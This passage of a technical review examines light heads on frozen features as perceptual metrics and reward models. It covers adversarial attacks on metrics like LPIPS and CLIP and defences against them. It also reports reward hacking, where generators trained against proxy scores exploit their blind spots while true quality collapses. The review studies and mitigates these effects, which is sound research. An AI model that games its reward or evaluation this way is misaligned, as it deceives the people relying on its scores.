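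PGD typically changed images only slightly, by about 1.3 brightness steps for LPIPS with AlexNet. Ghildyal and Liu checked the images by eye and assumed that people's votes would stay the same. That assumption seems safe for a change of one or two steps everywhere, but less so for the one-pixel attack, since a single bright pixel can be visible in a small patch.

Some perturbations computed on one metric also changed the judgments of others. Ghildyal and Liu computed theirs on LPIPS with AlexNet, first shifting pixels slightly and then adjusting their values. The strongest version reversed 43% of the correct judgments made by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those made by DISTS and 12% of those made by pixel difference.

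### A robust head on ordinary features

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make LPIPS more robust by adversarial training. At each training step, they computed a perturbation that increased the loss and trained on the perturbed patch. They trained only the channel weights and left AlexNet unchanged, so this tests whether a head can learn to rely on the more stable features.

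In the R-LPIPS paper's own tests, R-LPIPS was slightly more robust than ordinary LPIPS. With perturbations of 8/255 to one of the copies, the average score over the six BAPPS test sets fell from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. But the attack was probably weak, since Ghildyal and Liu reversed most of LPIPS's judgments with changes half as large. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* used a stronger attack, which changed the reference by up to 4/255, and R-LPIPS scored 7.0% on BAPPS and 16.2% on NIGHTS.

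### Guarantees and their price

A robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack may find more errors. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, wanted a guarantee instead. They built a network whose features never move further than the input does. If someone changes an image by a length of 0.1, its features move by at most 0.1. (Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.)

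Let f(x) be the features of the reference, scaled to length 1, and f(x₀) and f(x₁) those of the two copies. The metric uses cosine distance, so the gap between the two distances is the dot product of f(x) with f(x₀) − f(x₁). Changing the reference by a length ε moves f(x) by at most ε, so the gap changes by at most ε times the length of f(x₀) − f(x₁). The choice is therefore safe against any change to the reference shorter than

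radius = gap between the two distances / length of f(x₀) − f(x₁)

If the copies are at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 and their features are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2.

DreamSim's ordinary backbones cannot give this guarantee, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the constrained network to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then tuned it on NIGHTS. They encouraged large gaps by penalizing any triplet whose gap fell below a set margin.

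| Metric | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed at length 0.14 | Guaranteed at length 0.28 | Guaranteed at length 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | none | none | none |

LipSim gives up more than ten points of ordinary accuracy for guarantees that cover only tiny changes. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, shifts each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. An attacker who may change every value by 4/255 can make a change of length about 6.

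For larger changes, LipSim's robustness has to be tested with attacks, like any other metric's, and the result depends heavily on the attack. With changes of up to 0.03 per value, the version with margin 0.2 kept 75.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 15.2% under APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the attacks were equally strong.

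### Making the backbone robust

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the most informative experiments on small perturbations. They used 100 steps of APGD to attack the reference image in every NIGHTS test triplet, because changing that image affects both comparisons. With changes of up to 4/255, the accuracy of ordinary backbones fell to almost zero. One CLIP model dropped from 87.2% to 0.0%, and DINO from 90.2% to 1.1%. The LoRA-tuned DreamSim ensemble dropped from 96.2% to 0.5%.

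They then made CLIP itself robust with an existing method called FARE, which needs neither labels nor similarity judgments. Training starts from a copy of CLIP. For each ImageNet picture x, an attack looks for the small change δ that moves the copy's features furthest from the original CLIP's features for the unchanged picture. The copy's weights are then adjusted to shrink that distance:

loss = largest value of |φ_original(x) − φ_copy(x + δ)|² over all allowed δ

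Two passes through ImageNet are enough to train the copy. Its target is always CLIP's original features, so it can replace CLIP in systems that already use them. The researchers also tried TeCoA, an older method that trains CLIP to match perturbed pictures to the names of their ImageNet classes.

The table shows accuracy on NIGHTS before and after the attack for the three versions of CLIP, all with the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-B. The small networks and the LoRA versions learned from unperturbed NIGHTS triplets.

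| What turns features into a choice | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP (FARE) | Robust CLIP (TeCoA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, no head | 87.2 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 74.3 | 92.3 → 81.9 |
| Small network on frozen features | 90.2 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 78.2 | 94.5 → 84.4 |
| LoRA | 95.4 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 85.6 | 95.0 → 87.2 |

The robust scores don't seem to come from a weak attack. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 left the FARE model's score at 74.3%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients found no further errors. The same model kept 66.1% when the researchers limited the length of the whole change to 3, a kind of limit not used in training. FARE also worked on DINO, which kept 72.2%.

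Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and it did here for naming objects. CLIP's average accuracy over 13 classification datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2% with FARE and to 56.2% with TeCoA. On NIGHTS, however, both methods improved the zero-shot score. The researchers suggest that training against small perturbations suppresses features that mean nothing to people and makes the network rely less on texture and more on shape, which people also rely on.

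### Is the weakness in the features or the head?

Most of the weakness must lie in the features rather than the head. Ordinary CLIP fails completely even with cosine similarity and no head. Adding a small network makes no difference, and neither does tuning the backbone with LoRA on ordinary triplets. Replacing the backbone raises robust accuracy by 74 to 82 points with no head, and a small network then adds only three or four points.

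Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers started from a grey image and changed its pixels until its features matched those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, yet its features had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the photograph's. Measured with DINO features, the similarity was only 0.07. A head on ordinary CLIP receives almost the same input for the noise as for the photograph, so it would normally give them almost the same score. With robust CLIP, the resulting images showed the photograph's main shapes and colours. The pixel changes in this experiment are much larger than 4/255, but the results show that ordinary CLIP features constrain an image's appearance poorly.

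None of the small networks in the table were trained on attacked images, so a head built for robustness might do better. R-LPIPS is the closest test of this, and its low scores suggest that reweighting ordinary features is not enough. But R-LPIPS has only about a thousand weights, and it was trained on a different attack from the one it later failed against.

DISTS is better evidence that the readout matters. DISTS and one version of LPIPS both use VGG features, but PGD reversed 21% of DISTS's judgments and 88% of that LPIPS version's. Comparing overall statistics may help because a perturbation has to change a feature across the whole image to have much effect. But DISTS also smooths the features inside the network, so not all of the difference is due to the readout. The two metrics did equally badly under the one-pixel attack.

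*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Shumitskaya and colleagues froze the backbones of six image-quality metrics, including LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim, and trained only a few fully connected layers on top. These layers first reduce the features to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The method adds random noise to these numbers 2,000 times, scores each noisy version and returns the median. A perturbation that moves these numbers by much less than the noise barely changes the set of noisy versions, so the median hardly moves. They report that this reduced the effect of attacks on the score by 69.9%.

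The method also bounds how far the score can move. It translates a change in the features into a change in the image by dividing the noise level by the largest factor by which the backbone can amplify a small change to that image. This factor comes from the gradient at the original image, so the result is an approximation rather than a strict guarantee, as with the gradient bound for a linear head.

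Head design can therefore reduce the damage considerably, but it cannot recover information that the attack has removed from the features. If a perturbation gives one picture almost the same features as a very different one, a head that ignores this change in features will also miss the real difference between the two pictures.

### Why BAPPS is harder

Even the robust backbones do badly on BAPPS under attack. The FARE version of CLIP matches 74.0% of human judgments on ordinary patches but only 19.0% on attacked ones, and the TeCoA version falls from 74.1% to 26.8%. A small network trained on NIGHTS adds two or three points. The highest score under attack for any version, including those tuned with LoRA, is 30.2%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing that the attacker cannot influence.

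The size of the fall is approximate, because the scores with and without attack are calculated differently. Standard BAPPS scoring gives partial credit when judges disagree, so a metric that always picked the minority's choice would still score about 20%. Ordinary CLIP could score 0.0% under attack only if the attacked scores count the majority's choice alone.

Robustness depends heavily on the kind of damage. Robust CLIP trained with TeCoA keeps about 44% on the two sets of artificial damage but only 18% on the output of real programs. Two sharpened versions of a video frame may differ so little that a change of 4/255 can swap their order. The images in NIGHTS differ in pose or layout, so the attacker has to overcome a much larger difference. The researchers also enlarged the patches from 64 to 224 pixels across before the attack, which gives the attacker twelve times as many values to change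 and probably makes the attack easier.

### Scoring quality without a reference

No-reference quality metrics take a single image and predict its average quality rating. The attacker usually wants to raise the score, for example to make an image-enhancement program look better in a public comparison. These metrics have no reference image to limit which images could plausibly deserve a high score.

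Common examples are DBCNN, KonCept, HyperIQA, Linearity and TReS. All five are adapted networks, because their developers trained the pretrained image network on quality ratings along with the scorer. The FS-IQA versions of DBCNN, KonCept and HyperIQA are light heads, but their backbones come from existing quality metrics. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a light head on ordinary CLIP features, so it is probably as easy to attack as the CLIP metrics above. A shallow image-safety classifier on CLIP also lost all its accuracy under attack.

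Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, compared two defences on three adapted metrics. One adds a block of layers near the end of the network that approximately preserves the size of a perturbation instead of amplifying it. After adding it, the researchers remove a tenth of the weights and train briefly to recover accuracy. The other is adversarial training. The table gives each version's rank correlation with human ratings. The percentages show how much each defence reduces the score increase caused by an eight-step PGD attack.

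| Metric | Original | Norm-preserving block | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KonCept | 0.915 | 0.884 (55% less) | 0.815 (93% less) |
| Linearity | 0.926 | 0.921 (19% less) | 0.855 (25% less) |
| TReS | 0.918 | 0.919 (no change) | 0.886 (no change) |

The block lowers accuracy only slightly, but it gives modest protection. Adversarial training almost stops the attack on KonCept but lowers its correlation by 0.1, and it barely helps the other models. The position of the block also matters. When Meleshin and colleagues put it at the start of Linearity, the correlation fell to 0.766 and a one-step attack raised the score as much as before. However, the block sits inside the backbone, so this result is little evidence about heads.

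Adversarial training is awkward for quality metrics because nobody has rated the perturbed images. A perturbation may be faintly visible, which would make the original rating slightly too high. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) avoids assigning new ratings. It leaves some images in each training batch unperturbed as anchors, and penalizes the network for scoring a perturbed image above an anchor that people rated higher than the image's original version, or below one that they rated lower.

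BiRQA, which compares an image with a reference, is a compact network trained on four simple maps of the differences and textures in the images. It has no pretrained backbone, so it is not a light head. Under four attacks not used in its training, the defence raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The low correlations without the defence suggest that this weakness is common to networks trained in the ordinary way, including those without a large pretrained backbone.

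### Does this matter when nobody is attacking?

An attacker's perturbations may be a poor guide to ordinary use because they are extremely unusual. A camera or a compression program will not produce the one pattern in 150,000 dimensions that reverses a choice. A researcher who wants to sort holiday photographs by similarity can reasonably rely on accuracy on ordinary test images.

That is right as long as nobody gains from the score. But people also use these metrics to detect copied pictures, and an uploader may want a copy to go unnoticed. Gushchin and colleagues point out that search engines use quality metrics in ranking, and that developers can raise their results on public benchmarks by exploiting a metric's weaknesses. A generator trained on a score can exploit the same weaknesses, even if nobody has bad intentions.

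Sensitivity to patterns that people don't notice may also cause some errors on ordinary images. Without any head, robust CLIP matches 74% of BAPPS judgments, compared with 68% for ordinary CLIP and 70% for LPIPS. On NIGHTS, though, accuracy on unattacked images can hide the problem entirely. After tuning with LoRA, ordinary CLIP scores 95.4% and the FARE version 95.3%, but under attack the FARE version still scores 85.6% while ordinary CLIP drops to 0%.

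## What happens when systems are optimized against a light head

Developers can select outputs by a head's score, steer a generator towards high scores as it generates, or train the generator on the score. Researchers usually measure how much each method changes a system by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new system from the original. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, then average over the new system's outputs. At a divergence of 1, a typical output is about 2.7 times as likely as before.

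Best-of-N has a divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 outputs and 5.2 for 500. Training can produce a much larger divergence. In one run described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the quality of a language model's summaries peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell.

Gao and colleagues established the standard way to study this in 2022. It would have cost too much to ask people about every output, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judge. They trained smaller proxies on its choices, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

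best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. (The Gaussian model of best-of-N roughly corresponds to β = 0.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 outputs. It returns to zero only at d = 5, which would take more than a hundred billion outputs. Selecting among a few dozen outputs is therefore unlikely to cause such a collapse, though it can still fail to help. The proxies were adapted language models, so the constants for light heads may differ.

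### Choosing among sixteen outputs

Li and colleagues tested their heads on best-of-16, using captions and answers from two chat models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They checked the captions with CHAIR, which automatically detects mentions of objects that aren't in the photograph. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one such object, averaged over two sets of prompts and both models.

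| Caption used | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Written by always taking the likeliest next token | 37.1 |
| Random choice from 16 | 39.0 |
| Choice of the 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.6 |
| Choice of a head retrained on the generators' own errors | 32.0 |
| Best choice possible | 7.6 |

The 8B head did no better than random choice at finding the most truthful of 16 captions, although it had beaten GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, where most pairs test for hallucinations. To find out why, Li and colleagues added copies of captions, each with a single error, to the candidates. Their scorers ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. So the head could detect an edit, but this didn't help it find the most truthful of the unedited captions.

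Benchmark accuracy also poorly predicted how well a scorer chose answers. This table covers 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs. The log-likelihood scorer has no trained head and picks the answer to which the 2B model assigns the highest probability.

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | Answers by the 2B model | Answers by the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |
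| Log-likelihood, 2B | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 66.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

The 2B head leads the log-likelihood scorer by ten points on the benchmark, but its lead when choosing answers is less than three points, which is within the noise. Which of the two heads does better depends on which model wrote the answers. All three scorers beat the majority vote on the 8B model's answers because that model often gave the same wrong answer many times. On two standard question sets where agreement was a better sign of correctness, the vote beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

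### Retraining the head on the generator's own errors

Li and colleagues then changed only the training pairs. Automatic checkers marked the generators' own captions and answers as right or wrong, and the head learned to score the right ones higher. After training on 3,462 such pairs, the head chose captions that mentioned absent objects 5.1 points less often than captions written without selection. On prompts that supplied none of the training pairs, the improvement was 4.1 points. But the retrained head judged other models' responses less accurately, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced.

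Both changes make sense because a linear head's weights depend on the comparisons used to train it. The benchmark compares responses from different models, while best-of-16 requires fine distinctions between responses from one model. About 70% of the new pairs also came from question answering, so the head was trained on few examples from most of the benchmark's categories.

The same method worked for images. An image picked at random from 12 generated by Qwen-Image matched a demanding prompt 76.5% of the time, according to an object detector. Picking with a head retrained on the detector's outputs raised that rate by 5.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). Picking with ordinary CLIP raised it by 3.0 points, while picking with a head trained only on altered captions lowered it by 6.5.

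This remedy needs an automatic checker instead of annotators, so it works only for errors a program can find. No such checker exists for beauty or tact. The same checker also produced both the labels and the final results. CHAIR recognizes only certain kinds of object, and a caption can improve its score by mentioning fewer things. No people judged the chosen captions or images, so it is uncertain whether people would have noticed the improvement.

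### Averaging several heads

If several heads make different mistakes, their average overrates fewer outputs than a single head does. Sun and colleagues tested this with ten heads, either small networks or LightGBM models, on the same frozen features. Averaging the ten scores clearly improved results on both the helpful and the harmless task. The LightGBM models generally gained more, and the benefit was smaller when only about 5% of the training labels were wrong.

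Averaging cannot remove an error that all the heads share. Suppose the true quality of the outputs has a variance of 1, and each head adds an error with a variance of 1, half of which is shared by all heads. One head's score then correlates with quality at 0.71. Averaging ten heads raises the correlation to 0.80, and averaging a thousand raises it only to 0.82. Heads on one backbone probably share many errors because they depend on the same features. More accurate labels reduce the part of the error that differs between heads, which would explain why averaging helped less when the labels were good.

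Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit to conservative modelling, which usually means lowering the score when the heads disagree. A plain average doesn't do that, and reduced noise is a simpler explanation.

An ensemble of light heads adds little compute, since only the number of heads grows. An ensemble of ten adapted reward models normally requires training and running ten language models. The final evaluations here came from gold reward models, not people.

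### Steering an image generator

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, steered an image generator towards higher scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor. They used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly estimates what the clean image should be. Theirs generates an image and its CLIP embedding together. The aesthetic score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that embedding, so adding a multiple of the weights to the model's noisy embedding at each step favours images with higher scores. The aim is to change the probability of each image to

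new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score / 0.486)

where 0.486 is the standard deviation of the score over ordinary outputs. At λ = 1, the relative probability of an image with a score one standard deviation higher rises by a factor of 2.7. At λ = 3.5 the factor is 33.

They generated 1,536 images across 24 ImageNet classes and scored them with two more aesthetic predictors, MUSIQ and NIMA, which don't use CLIP. They also measured precision, the fraction of generated images whose features lie close to those of a real photograph of the same class. Held-out real photographs had a precision of 0.87.

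| Method | LAION score | MUSIQ | NIMA | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 |
| Best of 16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 |
| Shifted embedding, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 |
| Shifted embedding, λ = 12 | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 |
| Gradient through CLIP, λ = 5 | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 |
| Selection during generation, λ = 10 | 5.79 | 4.92 | 5.30 | 0.58 |

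Moderate steering gave about the same LAION score and precision as best-of-16, in a sixteenth of the computing time. Stronger steering raised all three aesthetic scores further but lowered precision. The lower precision shows that the images were moving away from the kind of picture the model had learned to make. That isn't necessarily bad, because a beautiful painting of a fish may lie far from every photograph of one.

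How a method raises the score seems to matter as much as the size of the increase. The gradient method computes at every step how the image should change to increase the score, as an adversarial attack does. At λ = 5 it raised the LAION score by 1.12, almost the same as the shifted embedding at λ = 12, but it raised MUSIQ by only 0.23, compared with 0.91 for the shifted embedding. The most likely explanation is that part of the change exploited CLIP's features without making the picture more attractive. At λ = 40, the gradient method's precision fell to 0.27.

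Shifting the embedding has a different weakness, which is that the finished images no longer match the embeddings closely when the steering is strong. At λ = 10, the generated embeddings scored about nine standard deviations above normal for their class, but the cosine similarity between the generated embedding and the finished image's own embedding was 0.72, compared with 0.82 without steering and 0.81 at λ = 3.5.

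Karczewski and colleagues tried two ways of keeping images realistic. In the first, the generator works on 16 images at once and repeatedly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. This kept precision at 0.58 even at a LAION score of 5.79, but it took about 15 times as long as the shifted embedding. In the second, the generator adds noise back after each step and repeats the step. This doubled the time and, without any steering, raised precision from 0.62 to 0.71. It also made the images slightly less varied.

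No people rated these images. MUSIQ and NIMA provide some independent evidence because they do not use CLIP, but both learned from AVA ratings, as did the LAION predictor. If AVA's voters overvalue dramatic lighting, all three scores will rise with dramatic lighting.

### Training image generators on the aesthetic score

Training changes the generator's weights, so it can move outputs further than selection does. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the decisions that led to high-scoring images more likely. They trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION score, using the names of common animals as prompts, and the generator drifted towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings. This would have been hard to foresee from the audit by Taylor and colleagues, which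 found that the predictor favours realistic art. Scores on existing pictures are evidently a poor guide to what a generator will produce when it is trained to maximise the score.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which computes how each of the generator's weights affects the score and adjusts the weights directly. This is much faster than reinforcement learning. With too much training on the aesthetic score, however, the generator produced almost the same high-scoring image every time. DRaFT trains LoRA matrices, which a user can scale down afterwards to get images between the original style and the new one. This takes no extra computation but loses part of the gain in score.

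Two methods from 2024 try to prevent the problem during training. PRDP, by Deng and colleagues, trains the generator to predict the difference in score between two of its own images from how much likelier it has made each one than the original model did. If its predictions are perfect, each image's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled score, as in reward tilting. This limits how far the generator can move from the original model. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, by Uehara and colleagues, instead changes the score. It fits a reward that is deliberately lower for outputs unlike the rated examples, so the generator gains less from exploring where the reward is unreliable.

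Both remedies give up some of the score for safety, and someone has to choose how much. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves its faults as well as its strengths. A conservative reward can discourage a new style, even one people would like, because nobody has rated anything similar.

Newer experiments show how easy it is to credit a head with an improvement that came from elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained the 2B chat model with DPO on pairs of its own outputs. The 8B head picked the better and worse outputs in one version, the automatic checkers picked them in another, and the choice was random in a third.

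| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all objects mentioned | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Chosen by the head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Chosen by automatic checkers | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| Chosen at random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

The head looks best on the first measure, but its captions were 7% shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes. On the second measure, which shorter captions don't automatically improve, it did only slightly better than random pairs. Li and colleagues also tried seven ways of training Qwen-Image on selected images. None clearly beat the original generator on the hard prompts, and the results for selected pairs were always within two points of those for random pairs.

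### A test with listeners

Bai and colleagues trained a music generator on 20 different rewards, including their head for predicting ratings. On average, the trained generator scored higher than the original on the reward it had trained on 81.45% of the time. In a listening test, people preferred the trained generator's music 60.95% of the time.

The listening result confirms that optimizing a score from pretrained audio features can produce music that people like better. But that score measured closeness to a set of exemplary pieces and used no human preference labels, so the result doesn't show whether optimizing a head fitted to ratings would have pleased listeners as much. The gap between the two percentages is only rough evidence that proxies can mislead, since the first percentage is an average over all 20 rewards.

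### Training language models on frozen probes

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes on a frozen language model to provide the reward. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The language model processes the response together with one criterion, and the probe uses the features of the last token to estimate the probability that the response meets it. Criteria about mistakes are reworded as things to avoid, so a high probability is always good. The probabilities are then combined like a judge's written verdicts.

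The labels for the probe used in reinforcement learning cost only about $2.43, which covered 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 responses. Wang and colleagues credit Xie and others with this approach and note that its main computational burden is a separate pass through the language model for every criterion. The rubrics average seven or eight criteria per response, so a probe that scores the whole response at once would need far fewer passes.

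Splitting a reward into criteria makes it easier to see which one the policy (the language model being trained) is exploiting. But the labels come from GPT-4o rather than people, so even a probe that predicted them perfectly would reward responses that GPT-4o overrates.

### Discounting scores that could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues try to make training safer without changing the reward model. They start from a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt and scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. A reply's advantage is its score minus that average. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training makes a bad reply more likely.

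With a linear head, one can calculate how easily a sign could change. Let h be the features of a reply and m the average features of its group. The advantage is A = w·(h − m). Changing the weights w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε times the length of h − m, so the sign is safe against any change shorter than

radius = |A| / length of (h − m)

This has the same form as LipSim's guarantee, except that the head's weights change instead of the image. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 1, but one is 2 away from the group's average features and the other is 10 away, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage. The second's advantage becomes −1, so training makes that reply less likely.

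Ono and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with eight possible replies and six features. The proxy and the true reward are both linear heads on those features. They agree on the first three features, but the proxy gives each of the last three a weight of 0.4, where the true weight is −0.1. Both heads score three replies as good and three as bad. The other two replies have only the last three features, in large enough amounts that the proxy ranks them highest although their true reward is negative.

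Ordinary training converged on those two replies, and the true reward collapsed. A penalty applied equally to all replies helped somewhat but was too conservative. SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward because the two misleading replies were far from the rest in feature space and had small radii. The toy problem suits the method, since the misleading replies are outliers by design. If a bad reply had ordinary features, its radius could be large, and the method would treat its score as reliable.

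The tests on language models used adapted reward models, in which training changed the backbone as well as the head. The proxies were trained on choices made by a gold model, which also judged the final outputs. For the models in this table, the gold model was an 8B reward model. Each score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against reference answers. Times are for the Pythia model on eight graphics cards.

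| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 7.5 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 10.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 7.5 |

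BSPO discourages outputs that the original model would hardly ever produce, and AdvPO lowers rewards where the reward model's estimates seem uncertain. SignCert-PO did best in two of the three columns, and in five of the six settings Ono and colleagues tested, but it was no better than ordinary training on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time because it uses only features that the reward model has already computed.

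The Pythia column includes a clear case of overoptimization. Under ordinary training, the win rate rose to 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end, while the proxy's score kept rising. Stopping at the right moment would have given most of SignCert-PO's improvement, but a developer would need reliable outside judgments to know when to stop. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training, and using full-sized reward models did not help. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ensemble helped with selection. But the two ensembles also combined their scores differently, so we can't tell whether the stronger optimization pressure of training caused the failure.

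SignCert-PO still needs a penalty for moving away from the original model, since quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. Refitting the reward model during training, so that it stays accurate on the policy's current outputs, also worked well. In single runs on the Pythia summaries, it raised ordinary training to 57.6% and SignCert-PO to 62.3%, but it required retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples.

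No people judged these outputs, and the win rates depend heavily on the judge. The SignCert-PO summaries from Pythia won 60.0% of comparisons with the original gold model as judge, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma-3-27B. All three judges ranked SignCert-PO above ordinary training, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate with the gold model. In practice, a developer would have to choose them using a smaller number of human judgments.

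Light heads might suit SignCert-PO better than the models in these tests. In an adapted network, the weights outside the head are uncertain too. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for changes to the head alone is at least as large as the radius for changes to all the weights, so the head-only radius can overstate how safe a sign is. With a frozen backbone, preference training sets only the head's weights. Even then, the radius doesn't measure whether the features lack something people care about.

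### Are light heads exploited sooner than adapted networks?

None of these experiments directly compares optimizing against a light head with optimizing against an adapted network. Gao and colleagues and Ono and colleagues optimized language models against adapted networks only, while Li and colleagues and Karczewski and colleagues optimized against heads only. A matched test would fit a light head and an adapted network to the same human choices, optimize the same generator against each, and have people judge the outputs at several stages.

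A light head could be either more or less robust to optimization than an adapted network. A small head has less capacity to learn errors in its labels, and developers can average or retrain many heads with little compute. But a generator can exploit any blind spot in the frozen features, and retraining the head cannot remove it. An adapted network can learn to detect a new kind of mistake once people have labelled it, although its extra weights may also create new errors for the generator to exploit.

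Whether the frozen features or the training pairs limit a light head may depend on the kind of judgment. Compared with random selection from the 16 candidates, Li and colleagues' retrained head removed only about a fifth of the caption errors that the best possible choice would have removed. If an adapted network trained on the same 3,462 pairs removed many more, the features would be the main limit, but if it did no better, the pairs would be the more likely cause.
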